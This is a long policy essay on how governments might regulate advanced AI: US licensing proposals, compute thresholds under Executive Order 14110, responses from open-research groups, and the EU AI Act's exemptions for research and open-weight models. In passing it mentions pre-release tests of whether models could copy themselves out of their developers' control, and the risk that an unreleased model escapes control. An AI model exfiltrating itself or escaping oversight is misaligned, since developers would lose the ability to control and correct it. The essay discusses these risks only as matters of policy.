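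Scherer thought this would be especially likely if computing power proved crucial. He cited an estimate that the human brain has exascale power, about 10^18 operations a second, or 100 million times the power of a typical laptop. A laptop would therefore need 100 million seconds, just over three years, to do what a brain does in one second. The figure in Altman's footnote is 2,000 times lower, which would cut the time to about 14 hours. The estimates were too uncertain to be conclusive, but on either one, someone with a few laptops in a garage was unlikely to build AGI. Governments might also be able to control AI research through hardware. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that progress in chips depended on a few expensive factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret.

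A third difficulty was that contributors might live in many countries and belong to no common organisation. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Its users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015, and contributors on a single day that month included people in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Some users gave no location. One country's rules would apply to only some of the contributors, and a court might struggle to decide who was responsible for a fault. Components could also come from people who had never heard of the project that used them.

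This objection applies mainly to open collaborations, because a regulator can hold a large lab's managers responsible. Scherer replied that courts already divide liability among the makers of a car's parts. Dividing liability helps after an accident if the court can identify the makers, but it does not let officials stop a project with scattered contributors beforehand. His broader reply was again that large organisations would lead the field. The objection therefore depends partly on AI being cheap to develop. Volunteers can write code on their own computers, but if training requires an expensive machine, someone has to own it or pay for access.

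Relocation is more of a problem with large funded labs. Scherer warned that firms could move AI work offshore if their home country's rules became too intrusive, and that many probably would. A company can hire staff abroad, but a university department can't easily leave its university. A scattered collaboration may have no need to move, since some of its members already live elsewhere. Scherer's argument depends on cheap infrastructure and a small physical footprint. Hughes made the more general claim that banning a technology drives it to other countries. That claim doesn't depend on either condition, because a foreign government might welcome even an expensive lab.

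Scherer's scheme partly addresses the problem of research moving abroad. If liability depends on sale, a company that moves its research is still liable when it sells to customers at home, but the scheme would not reach a foreign lab that gives its models away. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that regulation had to be global, since even one uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe, and they noted that many technologies had come under international regulation. They also reported a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that AI systems could act as treaty inspectors, with access to state secrets but permission to report only violations. McGinnis thought a treaty was hopeless. He argued that governments had failed to verify nuclear disarmament and that AI would be harder to check because it could be developed in many ways.

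The last argument was that rules restrain only conscientious developers. McGinnis applied it to countries, arguing that if the United States gave up advanced AI, rogue states would have more reason to pursue it. The economist James Miller made a related point about developers, each of whom may take a risk because they believe a competitor will otherwise take it first. This matters most for large labs near the front of the field, because they have a lead to lose. A small open group gives up less by obeying the rules, although its publications make any violation easier to discover.

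Critics and supporters of regulation drew opposite conclusions from this competition. McGinnis wanted to fund careful researchers so that they stayed ahead. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that a race could make developers less willing to accept delays for safety, which they saw as a reason to strengthen international coordination. Scherer's certificates would give careful companies a legal advantage to offset the disadvantages of caution. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that governments would also have to persuade researchers, because developers who considered the rules a nuisance might follow only their literal wording.

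Cheap AI would make this problem much worse, since any small group could ignore the rules and still compete. If AI proved expensive, far fewer groups could compete this way, but a hostile government could still pay for its own programme.

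## The 2023 licensing proposals and the response of open research groups

The expense of large language models settled, at least for a while, the argument over whether advanced AI would be cheap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reported that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create by mid-2023. Few organisations could spend that much, so a regulator would have had only a handful of developers to watch. For several months, licensing was a mainstream proposal in Washington, and the head of OpenAI supported it. None of the main proposals exempted nonprofits as such. They excluded small labs by applying only above some threshold of scale or capability, which some proposals defined much more carefully than others.

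### What would have needed a licence

Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He went further when he spoke, calling for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves out of their developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

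The phrase "any effort" includes charities and universities. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's principal entity was a public charity with full control of a for-profit subsidiary, so a loosely worded exemption for nonprofits might have freed OpenAI from the licence he was recommending. Asking for any exemption based on legal form would almost certainly have raised questions about his own company.

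Altman asked instead for an exemption by scale. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to define what the law would cover, he said that a threshold of computing power would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to stop open-source developers, individual researchers or startups working below the threshold, but he didn't promise them complete freedom, because "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems closer to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023, which implies that no developer, including OpenAI, would have needed one yet.

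Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would oversee "any effort" above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, restrict deployment and set levels of security. Companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" would not need licences or audits.

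This exemption explicitly covers open-source projects, but only if their models fall below a capability threshold. Above the threshold, an open lab would be in a worse position than a closed one, because an authority that can demand tight security for a model can in effect forbid its publication. Having no customers would not help a lab avoid oversight. Sutskever's later company, Safe Superintelligence, says it is building the kind of system that this authority would inspect.

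Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, produced a blueprint for legislation in September 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office would require "companies" to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting accidents. The body could also audit applicants.

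Of the four proposals, the senators' blueprint had the least clear consequences for nonprofits. It didn't define "companies", a term that might include a charity organised as a corporation but not a university department. It could therefore have exempted some academic groups by accident, as Altman's 2015 wording did. It also set no minimum size for high-risk models, so a small charity that built a face-recognition system for the police would have needed a licence if it counted as a company. Few labs could train a model comparable to GPT-4 in 2023, but a fixed comparison with that model would cover more labs as training got cheaper. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would have to define its key terms before it could license anyone.

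Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as unenacted in a September 2024 copy of its entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). By then, other senators had proposed a narrower framework, with safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers that would apply to "only the very largest and most advanced models" (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

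Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest case for a licence, although they presented it as one option among several. The government could license the deployment of frontier models and "potentially the development", or empower an authority to find and punish developers who broke safety standards. They defined frontier AI as foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Because this definition covers models that only might be dangerous, developers would have to start assessing risks before anyone knew what a model was able to do.

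This definition applies regardless of who owns the model or whether anyone pays for it, but it excludes narrow systems. It would not cover a chemistry group whose model designs toxic molecules, for example. The paper said more targeted laws should deal with such work, and acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for use in a statute.

Whether regulators licensed development or only deployment would matter a great deal to an open lab. If only deployment needed a licence, a university could train a frontier model and study it freely, but it would need a licence to publish the weights. The safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation* would make that licence hard to get, because developers would have to keep monitoring what people discovered about a model after release, repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards. An open lab can do the monitoring and the assessment, but it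 cannot update the copies other people hold.

### The origin of the 10^26 threshold

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could begin by looking at models trained with "some very large amount of computational resources". In a footnote, they said this might mean more than any model had used to date, and cited estimates that 10^26 operations would qualify.

President Joe Biden used the same figure, 10^26, less than four months later in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. His staff may have taken the number from this discussion, but the timing doesn't prove it. The figure was a guess at the upper limit of existing models, and nobody had measured the danger of models above or below it. The order set it provisionally and required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions as the technology changed.

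The order required developers of powerful general-purpose models to report to the government, but they did not need a licence or have to wait for a reply before going ahead. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans, their security, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

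Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. A university group could have used 3 × 10^24 operations to train a language model and stayed far below the general threshold, but the same amount used to train a model on genetic data would have been thirty times the biological threshold. This was the part of the order most likely to affect academic science. The Commerce Department planned to handle it in a separate survey.

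### Whom the order and the reporting rule would have bound

The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs from "companies", but reports on large computing clusters from "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". A university could therefore have argued that it didn't have to report training a very large model because it wasn't a company, though it clearly had to report owning a very large cluster.

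The department removed that argument when it proposed a detailed rule in September 2024. The rule's definition of a company "is not limited to commercial or for-profit organizations" and may include academic institutions, research centres and any other organised group of people (Federal Register, 2024). The duties fall on "covered U.S. persons", which include every American organisation, every citizen and permanent resident, and anyone else in the country. Even volunteers who trained a model together over the internet would have had to report if they were in the United States and passed the threshold. The rule had no exemption for research or for models that a lab gave away.

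Universities and nonprofits were included by law, but the department expected the rule to affect hardly any of them. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. US law also requires agencies to consider how their rules affect small organisations, including independent nonprofits. The department certified that this effect would be insignificant because small organisations don't typically have access to so much computing power.

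A lab above the threshold would have sent a quarterly email listing any training run over 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, and the lab would have had 30 days to answer. After its last such run, the lab would have confirmed for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The department estimated that this would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 respondents, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time, which a lab able to pay for a run of this size could afford.

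The content of the questions posed little risk to open labs. Officials would have asked what measures protected the model's weights, but the rule required a lab only to describe its measures, not to have any, so an open lab could have answered that it had published the weights. Closed labs would have had to reveal more, though the department promised to keep their answers confidential.

The rule never took effect. The Commerce Department had already used the order to send a mandatory survey, in January 2024, to companies it had identified as developers, so reporting had begun. But President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had made the rule final. This left American developers with no standing federal duty to report large training runs. Altman's emphasis had also shifted by May 2025, when he next testified before the Senate.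 He stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down", Fortune (2025) reported.

### Why chips made enforcement look feasible

By 2023, the older objection that officials could never find AI research was much weaker, at least for the largest models. OpenAI argued that tracking computing power and energy use could "go a long way" and offer some hope that an inspecting authority might work. This argument depends on large training runs needing a lot of equipment.

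A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, the chip would complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take a single chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. To finish in three months, a lab would need about 32,000 chips. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site would use about 45 megawatts. The lab would need suppliers to sell it the chips, house them and provide the electricity, and none of these suppliers would need to know whether the lab was a charity.

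The reporting duty for clusters was an attempt to use this fact. It would have applied to any networked machines with a combined theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 of the same chips. Owners would have reported each cluster's location and computing power, whatever they used it for. Officials could then have compared the reported clusters with the reported training runs and asked about any cluster whose owner had reported no training.

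The two thresholds didn't quite match. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example is less than a third of the reportable size, yet it could complete a reportable training run in three months. Officials would have learned of such a run only if the lab told them. Labs that rented their computers would probably not have filed cluster reports, since the duty fell on whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of the machines. Nonprofits would usually have rented, so the government would have had to match their reports with those of the cloud providers.

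Inspectors who count chips in data centres would also miss inexpensive further training of finished models. Anderljung and colleagues describe the case of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. A team at Stanford University then trained LLaMA further on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. The team took its model offline because of concerns about cost and safety but left the code and instructions available.

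The hardware argument therefore supports oversight of the first, expensive training run. It is a good answer to the claim that AI research can't be policed at all, but it doesn't help once the weights are public, which is why the licensing proposals called for checks before release. Proposals for international limits have had to address how long a fixed threshold stays useful as training becomes more efficient.

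### What the open groups said

The groups that published models, code or data in 2023 agreed that openness was valuable but disagreed about how much regulation they could accept. Most of their statements concerned the European Union's planned AI law or openness in general, and few addressed American licensing directly.

The clearest rejection of licences came from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, a small lab that does research and teaches machine learning for free. Anderljung and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper. Within days of its release, he published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argued that licensing and surveillance of models would probably be counterproductive because they would concentrate power. He compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, and argued that nobody can guarantee such tools will never do harm. He wanted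 governments to regulate the use of models rather than their development.

Howard argued that people who have a model's weights can adapt it to any purpose, while customers can do only what the provider allows. If licences restricted the weights of the strongest models to a few companies and governments, those few would hold a growing advantage over everyone else, and others would have a strong incentive to steal or leak the weights. This objection is about power, so it would remain even if the licence were free and the regulator perfectly honest. It offers no way to stop someone from using a published model to make a weapon. Howard accepted that risk because he thought society would be safer with many well-equipped defenders than with a few guardians, a view close to Altman's in 2015.

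LAION, a German nonprofit known for its huge open datasets of captioned images, was less opposed to regulation. In April 2023, before the Senate hearing, it sent the European Parliament *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*. The letter warned that requiring researchers to monitor or control how others used their models might make open release impossible and would entrench large firms. It asked for legal requirements proportionate to risk and for public computing facilities.

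A month earlier LAION had petitioned for an international, publicly funded research centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, supervised by democratic institutions. The American rule would have required reports on clusters starting at roughly that size. LAION therefore wanted open research to reach the scale where oversight begins and accepted public supervision, which shows that not all open groups simply wanted governments to leave them alone.

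EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers trying to reproduce OpenAI's models, and it became a nonprofit in 2023. That July it joined LAION, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future in the paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The six organisations supported the law's aims and accepted that developers of foundation models should have duties. They asked that these duties be proportionate and that sharing a component in a public repository not by itself make its author subject to the law.

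Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, took a similar position. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told a US House committee in June 2023 that openness helps keep AI companies accountable. He also described safeguards his company already used, including documentation for models and controls on who could download the riskier ones. A mild reporting rule would have required little more. Hugging Face earns money from the open models on its site, so it also had a commercial interest in supporting openness.

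Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation with a commercial subsidiary, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his order. The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They worried that governments would rush into the wrong kind of regulation and concentrate power in a few companies. The statement doesn't reject regulation or take a position on licences above a particular threshold. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed it. Meta was spending heavily on models with downloadable weights, so this side of the debate also had large corporate backers.

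The proposed thresholds would not have covered these nonprofits in 2023. EleutherAI's largest language model had 20 billion parameters and trained on about 470 billion tokens. This took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. The groups had more reason to worry about the undefined terms in the Blumenthal–Hawley blueprint and about losing access to new models. Small labs often build on weights released by bigger developers, so a licence that kept Meta from publishing its next model would have hurt researchers who never came near the threshold.

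### Regulatory capture and the licensing authors' replies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it, or shapes the rules to suit itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported licensing, warned of this at the Senate hearing. Hendrix quotes him as saying that rules might only appear to do something while they "keep out the little players", because only big companies could bear the burden.

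There were reasons to be suspicious of the licensing proposals. Altman was asking for a licence that OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to obtain. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praising the senators' blueprint as "a strong and positive step". *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, seven of whom listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. The paper notes that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in it or endorsement by an author's organisation.

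Not all established firms wanted licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that the country didn't need a new AI agency and should regulate particular uses of AI. IBM was not among the leaders in large models, so its position also suited its business. The witnesses' interests are a reason to examine each proposal's details, but they don't determine whether licensing is a good idea.

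Altman's main reply was that licensing would apply only above a threshold. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI and Google, and that regulators should not give smaller companies a burden that only a large one could handle. This is a sufficient answer for most nonprofits, because they would never have to apply for a licence. It is a weaker answer for a growing lab. A public consortium that raised enough money to train its first frontier model would face the full cost of a licence just as it began to compete with companies that already had lawyers and testing teams.

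A small number of developers would also have been easier for a licensing agency to oversee. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and the benefit he named was that the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. Open groups regarded the small number of developers as a problem that public policy should correct. If they had succeeded in spreading the largest training runs across dozens of universities and consortia, a licensing agency would have had more work, and being able to count chips would have mattered more to it.

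Anderljung and colleagues agreed with much of what open groups said about openness. They called the release of models "an important public good" that lets academics study systems they couldn't otherwise afford and helps the public hold developers accountable. But they disagreed about the most capable models, and compared releasing one to disclosing a software flaw, which security researchers delay until the affected company has had time to repair it. They thought developers should likewise hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that deployment was safe. The comparison is imperfect because the embargo on a software flaw ends when the repair is ready, while a dangerous model may never have an equivalent date, so an open lab could wait indefinitely.

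The licensing paper proposed developing standards through processes that included many kinds of experts and organisations. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, to limit capture and the movement of people between the agency and industry. These are sensible measures against favouritism by officials, but neither guarantees open labs a say in where the threshold lies. A small nonprofit might have nobody to send to a year of technical meetings, while a large company can send several people.

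OpenAI has since adopted some of its critics' language. In a statement on federal policy current in September 2026, it calls for democratically accountable standards and independent verification without "entrenching incumbents", and says both open and closed models are necessary. It now argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier labs largely set their own rules today. In 2023, Howard feared that regulation would increase it. Which of them is right would depend mostly on whether a regulator let developers publish capable models, and OpenAI's general promise to support open models doesn't commit it to a position on that.

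## The European Union's AI Act and its exemptions for research and open models

Legislators signed the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) on 13 June 2024, while the US Commerce Department was still drafting its reporting rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the binding law about three years earlier. The Act has no general exemption for nonprofits. A lab's duties depend on why it built a model, whether and how it released the model, and how much computation it used. A lab that releases nothing will usually have no duties under the Act. A nonprofit that releases a large open model will usually have at most two main duties: adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

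### Models made only for science

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any AI system or model specifically built and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with its output. According to Recital 25, the law should respect freedom of science. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's articles without creating duties.

The exemption does not depend on an organization's legal form. A company's research group can use it, and a charity loses it by building the model for any second purpose, such as running a public chatbot. Under the same recital, all other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research.

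Publishing a model makes the research exemption harder to apply. Suppose a university group trains a language model to study how it stores facts. The exemption clearly covers the model while the group experiments on it, and probably still does if the group shares it with scientists who want to check the results. If anyone may download the model and build products with it, the claim that research was its *sole* purpose is much weaker. A research-only licence would support the claim, but it would disqualify the model from the Act's relief for open models, which requires a licence that permits commercial use. A lab therefore has to choose which exemption to seek when it writes the licence.

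### Work before release

A lab that fails the sole-purpose test may still be exempt if its work is at an early enough stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the lab places it on the market or puts it into service. This covers product development as well as pure science, but not tests in real-world conditions. Other EU law still applies, and it mostly governs any harm during testing inside the lab.

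The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both exclusions end at release, so they only temporarily exempt a lab like Ai2, whose purpose is to publish its work.

### Whether a free download is commercial

The main duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers can be people, companies, public authorities or any "other body", inside or outside the EU. The definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a lab that gives its model away can still be a provider. But placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university might argue that uploading its model is not a commercial activity.

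The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't settle whether the Act applies to nonprofit labs that publish their models. Their examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository for download, with no exception for noncommercial uploaders. But the Commission adds that these examples depend on the legal definition, and refers readers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a nonprofit can count as commercially active if it operates in a business-related context. Officials consider how regularly it supplies the product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities normally don't count as commercial activity.

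A university group that uploads one model alongside a paper has a good case under this test. Ai2's case is weaker because it regularly releases models for others to build on. Neither result is certain, since the guidelines don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission came closest to exempting noncommercial research in a footnote, where it explained why it had raised its proposed compute threshold for general-purpose models. Some of the smaller models it had used as examples were trained by academic groups or research nonprofits only for research, and it considered them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This suggests that officials aren't eager to pursue such groups, but the higher threshold applies to everyone, and the footnote doesn't exempt a research nonprofit whose model exceeds it.

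### General-purpose models and the relief for open ones

Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or predict the weather would not count as general-purpose, because it can't do a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on DNA would probably not count for the same reason, although Biden's order set a stricter threshold for such models. The university group in the earlier example used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a language model, which is thirty times the EU threshold.

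Article 53(2) exempts labs that release some open models from part of their obligations. To qualify, a lab must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The table shows the effect. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

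| Duty | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Other general-purpose model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
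| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | No | No | Yes |

The Commission kept the two remaining duties because releasing weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data a lab used or whether it respected copyright. A fully open lab can write the summary easily, since it already publishes its data. The duty is more of a burden for labs that release weights but keep their data secret, as most labs with open releases do. All providers must also cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers.

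### Licences and monetisation

The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone interested must be able to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence limited to noncommercial or research use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large users to buy a separate licence. A charity that bans commercial use of its model would therefore have more duties than one that lets companies use it freely, provided both count as providers of general-purpose AI models.

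A lab may verify users for security without losing the relief, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. But if LawZero released a model only to safety researchers it had chosen, it would probably lose the relief, because access would not be open to anyone interested.

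The lab must also not monetise the model. Monetisation includes charging for commercial use, requiring users to buy support, and hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. The Commission also counts requiring users to provide personal data, unless the lab needs the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. Optional paid services don't count if the model remains free and fully usable without them, so a nonprofit could sell training courses or a premium version to fund its work.

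The Commission's examples of monetisation concern what a lab takes from its model's users, and none involves grants or donations. A gift like Google's to Ai2 therefore shouldn't count as monetisation unless the donor gets something like paid access in return.

### Labs that modify another lab's model

The Commission considers a lab that modifies another developer's model to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

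The further training described earlier, on 10 billion tokens, used a thousandth of the compute of the original run. The group would have had to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to become a provider. If it didn't know the original model's training compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A lab that exceeded the threshold would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary only for its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new one would be presumed to have it too, and the lab would take on the full safety duties.

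This rule is lenient toward labs such as LawZero that plan to adapt open-weight models, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation, so a group could remove them and republish the weights without becoming a provider under the indicative test.

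### The 10^25 threshold

The Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in Biden's order. Above it, an open licence no longer exempts a lab from any of the Act's duties. The lab must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including after publication, when it can't change the copies other people hold. These duties don't outright forbid publishing the weights, but a lab that publishes them has to deal with most of the danger beforehand.

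The method of counting computation slightly favours open labs. A lab must include the computation it spends generating artificial training data, even data it discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out failed experiments and tests of the finished model. Any estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

A lab can also contest the classification. The Commission has said that the standard for "most advanced" will rise as the field progresses, so a public consortium whose model passed 10^25 operations but was well behind the leading ones would have a reasonable case. The consortium would have to prove it, and its duties would continue until the Commission agreed. Safeguards wouldn't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent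 capabilities or impact.

The timing of notification is harder to reconcile with the exclusion for work before release. The Commission wants providers to estimate their computation before the main training run and notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Citing the Act's recitals, it reasons that large training runs need planning and computing capacity reserved in advance, so a provider can know before training ends whether it will cross the threshold. A lab planning to publish could therefore have to notify the Commission while still doing what Article 2(8) describes as excluded development.

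### Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its makers released it in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so it didn't get the extra two years that the Act gives to older models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that the larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

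6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The team's own estimate, which counts the operations in each part of the model, is 6.74 × 10^24 for the main training run, excluding the later training that turned the model into an assistant. This is 67 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about two-thirds of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Even if the true figure were 30% higher, at 8.8 × 10^24, it would be below the systemic-risk threshold. A model with the same design would have crossed that threshold at about 22 trillion training tokens.

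The exemption for scientific research probably doesn't apply. The team used the training run for science, for example by planting false facts about Pokémon in the training data to see whether they would survive later training. But the team also describes the models as suitable for "a broad range of development use cases", which is a second purpose. The exclusion for work before release ended when the weights went online.

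It is less clear whether the release was commercial. Public universities released the model for free, but they meant it for wide use and plan further versions. If the release was noncommercial, they aren't providers and have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models. If it was commercial, the licence and the published materials should qualify for the open-source relief. The universities would then need a copyright policy and a training summary, but no EU representative, even though Switzerland is outside the EU. The Commission says the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

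Hernández-Cano and colleagues appear to treat the rules as relevant to their work. They say they filtered the data so that the models would "comply with data provisions of the EU AI Act and similar regulations". Website owners can block crawlers with a file called robots.txt. If a site was blocking any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, the team excluded its pages from the training data, including pages archived as far back as 2013. This cut the English dataset from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. The team also changed the training method to make the models less likely to repeat texts word for word.

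This is the developers' own account, and it covers only data, not the whole Act. But they published the scripts they used to prepare the data, so outsiders can check much of the account. It is also good evidence that a public lab can meet the Act's remaining duties for open models while losing a tolerable share of the available text, in this case 4% to 8%.

### A more capable model that stays in the lab

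Suppose another lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, more than seven times as many as Apertus, lets only its own researchers use it, and has no plans to release it. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties don't apply to a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The lab would not have to provide a notification, safety evaluation or training summary. If the model served only scientific research, Article 2(6) would also exclude it.

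The lab would lose this protection if it used the model to run a service for customers or to screen job applicants. The Act can also be read more strictly. Putting a system into service can include a developer's own use of it in the EU, and a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A general office assistant used by the lab's staff might therefore trigger the duties, although the recital's exception for internal processes suggests it would not. Safe Superintelligence, based in the United States and Israel, would have no duties on either reading while its models and their output stayed outside the EU.

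The contrast shows how much the Act is a law about products. Apertus's developers may have to account for their training data because they shared their model, while the lab with the more capable model doesn't have to tell the Commission that the model exists. This approach is defensible for risks that come from wide use, but it leaves a serious gap if a model could, before release, escape its developers' control or help them build something more dangerous.

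### What open groups asked for and obtained

Open groups had reason to worry during the negotiations. The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023 according to European Sources Online, would have applied its duties for foundation models even to open-source models. In July, the group of six that included EleutherAI, LAION and Hugging Face also asked for a research exemption that allowed limited testing in real-world conditions, in addition to the proportionate duties and the protection for shared components described earlier.

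Advocates of open models had won substantial concessions by the time negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Providers of open models without systemic risk received the relief in Article 53(2) and have no duty to monitor their users, which largely addresses LAION's earlier warning about such a duty. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions or need transparency measures such as labels on deepfakes. Suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, don't have to help the makers of high-risk systems comply. Under the recitals, putting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

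The groups' requests failed on other points. The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, though the Act permits some such tests under separate rules. Providers of open models still have copyright and data-summary duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk got no exemptions. It's also hard to say how much the groups influenced the result, because Mistral, a French company that releases model weights, and several governments were also pressing for lighter rules.

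### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and order a provider to recall a model. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

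For a nonprofit, the maximum fine would usually be the fixed €15 million, since 3% of turnover exceeds that only when turnover is above €500 million a year. A charity with a budget of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its entire budget, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. A recall would have less effect on an open lab than on a closed one, because downloaded copies of the open lab's model would remain.

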